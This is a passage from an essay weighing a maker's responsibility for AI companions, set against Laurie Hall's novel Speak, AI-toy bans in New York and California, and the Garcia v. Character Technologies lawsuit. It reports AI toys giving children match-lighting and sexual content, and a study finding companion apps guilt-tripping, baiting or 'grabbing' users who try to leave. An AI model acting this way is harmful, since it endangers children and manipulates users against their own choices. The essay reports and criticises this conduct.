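In 2015, the year *Speak* appeared, Mattel released Hello Barbie. According to the California committee, the doll sent children's words to a server, picked a reply from thousands of scripted lines and could mention a detail again weeks later. It left the market over privacy concerns. The toys that led to the new laws run on large language models, programs that compose their own answers instead of choosing from a script, and the first complaint against these toys is about what they say.

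The U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organization, tested four such toys in 2025, three of which used some version of ChatGPT. The committee's account focuses on Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy. The bear told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to strike a match while advising them not to do so alone. When they brought up sexual topics, it discussed them and introduced others.

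PIRG tested toys again in 2026. In *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026), the group reports that FoloToy had repaired Kumma's weak safeguards but had become less open about which model it uses. The robot Miko 3 had become "much less clingy", and parents could turn off its chatbot. But TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) describes a toy rabbit and a toy panda that gave PIRG detailed accounts of sex. In separate tests by NBC News, a plush cat for children as young as three talked about firing squads. Several large retailers then stopped selling these toys.

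Such tests show what an adult looking for trouble can get a toy to say, but not how often children hear it, and they provide little evidence about attachment. Kumma's repair suggests that unsafe talk is partly an engineering problem, which a company may solve.

The politicians' stated reasons are broader. Hochul warned that the toys could hold inappropriate conversations, manipulate children's feelings and endanger their privacy. In California, Senator Steve Padilla's office adds addictive features to the list in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. None of them complains that the toys think too much like people, which is the objection in Hall's Texas.

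Some of their supporters come closer to it. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics told the committee that children are prone to becoming emotionally dependent on technology that mimics empathy. Sherrie Rollins Westin, who runs Sesame Workshop, has ruled out an AI Elmo because it might compete with the bond between adult and child. Making the AI Elmo better behaved would not resolve her objection and might strengthen it.

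The legal definitions also refer to lifelikeness. California's law covers chatbots that give "human-like responses" and can sustain a relationship. For New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a "human or human-like relationship" by remembering past conversations, asking emotional questions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A babybot would almost certainly qualify. But the test concerns the relationship a toy simulates, so nobody has to measure how far its mind is from a human one.

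These definitions don't fully match the reasons for the bans. A safe toy would be illegal in New York if it remembered a child and asked how she was feeling, while a toy that explained how to light matches might be legal if it forgot every conversation. Supporters could fairly reply that a broad pause is easier to enforce than a judgement on every toy's conversation, and that they want time to write better rules. R.J. Cross of PIRG welcomed New York's law as a pause for that reason, and thinks there could be room for toys that really teach.

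MARY3 has no body, so New York's toy law would not cover it, but a separate New York law might. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that companies must block certain features for users under 18, such as pretending to be a friend. The law firm Fox Rothschild, summarizing the bill before Hochul signed it, says the forbidden outputs include anything deceptive about the program's lack of sentience. MARY3's opening disclosure to Gaby would be allowed, but its "I know how you feel" probably would not. New York has therefore restricted both the body and the voice, while Hall's legislators banned only the body.

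The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* says that a task force will study the toys' risks during the five-year ban. The first draft of the bill included a section on an interagency study, but the amended version that Hochul signed does not. The ban will therefore lapse in February 2032 whether or not anyone has found out how having the toys, or losing them, affects children.

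## How far the maker is responsible

Texas tried Stephen Chinn on three charges, which Strong lists in her review: knowing creation of mechanical life, intent to endanger the morals of children, and continuous violence against the family. He is serving a life sentence. In his memoir, he says people sent him to jail for "unnatural hubris", which isn't one of the charges, though he partly agrees that he has always been proud.

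### The charges and the exhibit

Two of the charges depend on what Chinn knew or intended. He is guilty of knowingly creating mechanical life only if he made something alive and knew it, and of intending to endanger children's morals only if he meant to endanger them. Another charge, "continuous violence against the family", is a real offence in Texas. It involves assaulting a relative or partner at least twice within a year and normally carries two to ten years in prison. Nothing in Chinn's account suggests that a babybot ever hit anyone, so the prosecutors presumably argued that the dolls injured families by drawing daughters away from them.

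Chinn's lawyers offered Gaby's chat with MARY3 to rebut the charge of creating life. They must have reasoned roughly that the babybots used MARY3's program to speak, and that this program wasn't alive. MARY3 tells Gaby that it is a program and not human, and Texas itself classes it as non-living. On this reasoning, the dolls weren't alive either, and Chinn can't have knowingly created life.

The obvious gap is that MARY3 lacks the senses the dolls had. A program's denial is also poor evidence, because a programmer can make it deny anything. MARY3 doesn't quite deny being alive, either. When Gaby asks, "You're not alive?", it calls itself "a cloud-based intelligence" and gives its Turing-test score. Gaby later wonders whether it is really a person pretending to be a machine, which could weaken the defence's case with a jury.

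The exhibit also shows the jury a sick girl who has stopped speaking and confides in a machine. If the jurors accept that the program is lifeless, then Chinn did not create life. But it would also mean that girls spent their childhoods caring for things that felt nothing, which supports the prosecutors' case about children's morals. The chat helps Chinn in one respect, because it places the illness after the confiscation. Nothing in it suggests the girl knew that a court would read it.

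### Chinn's arguments

Chinn defends himself in his memoir by arguing that people were headed towards robots with or without him. "Why should I be punished for the direction of our planet's spin?" he asks, in a passage that Strong quotes.

Chinn may be right about robots in general, but it doesn't follow that somebody else would have made this doll, with this much memory and this little friction, and sold it for children to raise from infancy. Even if somebody would have, that wouldn't excuse him, just as a court doesn't excuse a thief because another thief would have taken the same thing. Hall seems to distrust the argument too. One of her epigraphs, from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, describes a science so complete that "man will no longer have to answer for his actions", an idea the narrator despises. Chinn eventually drops the argument himself. Michael Schaub's NPR review quotes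 him realizing in prison that people "are free to unravel our patterns", which would mean that he had been free to stop.

Chinn also suggests that parents drove their daughters to the dolls by being "too mechanical" themselves. Even if they did, their share of the blame doesn't necessarily reduce his. Neglected children are easier to hook, so anyone who sells to them needs to take more care. Chinn was also one of those parents. According to Strong, he became so absorbed in creating MARY3 that even his wife's diagnosis of ovarian cancer couldn't rouse him.

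Chinn's best argument is that he meant the dolls to show children how much more human a child is than a digital doll. If the jurors believed this, they should have acquitted him of intending to endanger anyone's morals. But the design worked against his aim. A child would notice the difference most easily in a doll that was plainly worse than a person at conversation, but Chinn took a program with a good memory and added empathy and personality, each of which made the difference harder to see.

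### What he heard at Ramona's door

A maker can be responsible for a harm because he intended it, because he foresaw it and went ahead anyway, or because he failed to look for it when a careful person would have. Criminal courts generally treat intent as the worst of these, and the failure to look is roughly what civil courts call negligence.

When Chinn passed his daughter's bedroom, he heard what he calls "gentle, melodic conversations" between Ramona and her doll. The scene doesn't suggest that he wanted to harm her, and it is weak evidence that he foresaw any harm, because the conversations can't have sounded alarming. But he knew that she cared little for other children, and nobody was better placed to ask why. Ramona was the first child to have a babybot, so her use of it was the longest trial of the dolls, and it was still going on down the hall from him as they spread to her classmates.

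Karl Dettman's refusal to give MARY a memory was another warning, though Chinn may not have known his reasons. The real world had also provided one in the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 with a baby alien on its screen that died if its owner neglected it. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) describes it as a forerunner of AI companions. Children and adults knew it wasn't sentient but became extremely attached to it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle concluded at the time that objects that prompt people to care for them push people's "evolutionary buttons", whether or not the objects understand anything. Anyone designing a doll in the 2020s for children to raise could have known this.

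He is harder to blame for the freezing, because it followed a confiscation that he did not order. He could fairly say that the officials who took the dolls are responsible for the effects. But even without foreseeing a ban, he could have foreseen that a child might lose her doll, since dolls break, batteries fail and companies close. A careful maker would have asked what would happen to the child then.

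Negligence therefore fits Chinn better than any of the three charges, and a civil case would have suited the facts better than a criminal one. The exhibit has the name of the Supreme Court of Texas on it, which in reality hears civil appeals, not criminal trials.

Chinn is sorry that the children suffered, wants to make amends for his part in it, and says he isn't asking for "unearned forgiveness". He wants to know what mistakes he made. For Ramona's sake he even wishes his sentence had been harsher, though not longer. He would like the state to send him to the hangar with his dolls, or to let him observe his daughter's troubles and go with her when she visits the sick children. All these punishments involve leaving prison, which is a reason to doubt his motives, but he has a point about the sentence he got. He has a koi pond, a turn at the computer and another inmate's secret caviar. If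 his fault was that he didn't look, prison makes it easy for him to continue that way, because its walls are too high to see over.

### Who else might share the blame

Schaub, in the NPR review, thinks Hall presents Chinn as an oblivious, well-intentioned misfit who realized too late what he was responsible for, rather than as a villain. That description seems right, but obliviousness excuses Chinn less than it would a bystander, because he builds thinking machines for small children.

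Strong spreads the responsibility much further. She argues that every piece of technology has a group of people behind it, that society decides how fast it advances, and that Chinn and Eva "take the fall for humankind". But people can contribute to a thing without being responsible for it. Mary Bradford kept a diary at sea in 1663 and had no way of knowing that a doll would recite it. BookPeople count the little girls among the dolls' makers, since the girls gave the dolls their experience. If contributing were enough, Gaby would share the blame for her own illness. Responsibility depends more on who could have known of the danger and could have changed the design or refused to sell it. That points to Chinn and whoever financed and sold the dolls with him.

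Most real AI companions come from companies that earn more when people use them for longer. Hall hardly shows the people at such companies. Michelle Dean, reviewing the novel for the Guardian, objected that it leaves out power and manipulation, and BookPeople also noticed that corporate and government technology is missing. Chinn makes a doll because he wants company for his daughter, and he seems unlikely to have planned how to keep girls talking for longer.

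### How companion apps answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They had the language model GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and then say goodbye with a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand.

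In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to goodbyes were emotionally manipulative. The share was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.AI, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. Most often the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, protested that the companion needed the user, or described grabbing the user by the arm. The remaining app, Flourish, a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation, did none of this in 200 goodbyes. This weakens Chinn's argument about the planet's spin, because even if companion chatbots were inevitable, their makers evidently didn't have to make them clingy.

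To test whether the tactics work, the researchers then asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied its answer. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for about 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. Many people who wrote back politely repeated that they were leaving. One, whose companion had just described seizing them by the arm, suggested meeting again after eight that evening.

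The participants stayed only an extra minute or so, which is not addiction, and they were all adults who had known the companion for fifteen minutes. Appeals to guilt had no measurable effect on them. Such appeals might have more effect on a girl who had raised her companion from infancy, but nobody has tested this. Appeals to curiosity don't seem to depend on a long relationship, since the promise of one more thing worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

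In a final experiment, people thought worse of a company, and were more willing to hold it liable, when its companion begged or grabbed users to make them stay. Promising users one more thing did the company no measurable harm. A company that followed only its engagement figures would therefore tend to choose the tactic its customers mind least.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these replies come from developers' instructions or from training, and whether designers know how common they are. The answers affect how much blame the designers deserve. If they wrote the replies themselves, they intended to keep people talking. If the replies came from training, the company may be more like Chinn at the bedroom door, except that it can search its own records and count how often they occur.

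Dean's objection holds up well against this evidence, though Hall did write one exchange of the same kind. MARY3 tells Gaby that when she is away, it only waits. Gaby doesn't answer, and MARY3 calls after her twice.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An American court came close to deciding what the maker of a companion AI owes a child. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google. She alleged that a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, had encouraged him shortly before he died, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026). She also said it had presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist. Her lawyers argued that the company had few if any ways to protect him or alert an adult,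 LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) reports.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots say, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that their output was speech. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let Garcia's negligence claims proceed. Chinn's prosecutors had left negligence out and tried to prove knowledge and intent.

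The judge also let claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. This theory is a more usable version of Strong's idea because it lets a court trace responsibility back through a chain of suppliers without extending it as far as the novel's Puritan diarist.

In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit while giving the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026) adds that the settlements covered cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms were not available when the news broke. Settling may well have been the best result for the families, but their allegations were never tested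 at trial, and other makers learned less about what the law requires of them.

### What California requires

A legislature can set duties before anyone is hurt. The California Legislature did so with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if it could mislead a reasonable person. They may not run a chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring people at risk to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must tell the child that the chatbot is AI, remind the child to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. As under the state's toy ban, anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000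 per violation.

The California Legislature's analysis of *SB 243* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to address "emotional manipulation risks", but the law does not mention guilt, flattery or farewells. A companion may plead with a child to stay, as long as it reminds her every three hours that it isn't human and that she should take a break. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that almost all users realize they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing this doesn't change how their brains respond. MARY3 tells Gaby almost immediately what it is, and she still confides in it.

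A newer statute, Adam's Law, addresses the problem much more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it replaces SB 243's rules for minors. It requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship, encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging her from taking breaks (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). By default, children can use the chatbot for no more than an hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Also by default, it may not carry its memory of one conversation into the next, with some exceptions from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings.

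A babybot would break many of these rules. It was a child's own because it remembered her, and California will require such memory to be off unless a parent turns it on. The rule most relevant to Chinn requires an operator that admits children to assess how a new chatbot might harm them before releasing it, and to document what it has done to reduce the risk. Independent auditors will check compliance.

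Eichen and Leong (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but most of its duties start on 1 July. Since it repeals the old rules for minors, California seems to have left a six-month gap in which it requires neither the reminders every three hours nor most of what will replace them.

The $1,000 per violation looks small beside a life sentence, and a rich company might treat it as a running cost. But civil claims can reach a careless company without proof that anyone meant harm, and the money goes to the people who were hurt. Gaby gets no money from Chinn's imprisonment. Other makers also learn the wrong lesson from it, since one who feared the same punishment could leave out the senses, keep the program legal, and still have it beg children not to log off. Prison might be right for someone who knew that a product was endangering children and hid it, but nobody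 shows that Chinn did.

### When the maker stops

SB 243 has no rule about closing a service, and the official digest of Adam's Law doesn't mention one. One objection to such a duty is that no company can run a chatbot for ever, and a bankrupt one can't pay for anything, as Moxie's owners nearly found. But the company invited the attachment and made money from it, which is a reason to impose some duty. A modest one seems affordable if the maker plans for it before launch. It could include several weeks' notice, a chance to say goodbye, a copy of the memories, and software held in reserve so that owners can run the companion themselves.

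Adam's Law may even cause a small loss of this kind. When the default settings start to apply in July 2027, a chatbot that a 12-year-old has talked to for a year could lose its memory of her overnight. Replika's users mourned a companion that had changed less, so operators would do well to warn children and their parents.

Chinn could also have let families copy their dolls' memories. MARY3 stayed legal but didn't have the memories of Gaby's doll. With a copy, she might still have had them after the trucks took the doll away. It is hard to say whether talking to a program that had those memories would have comforted her or kept her grieving.
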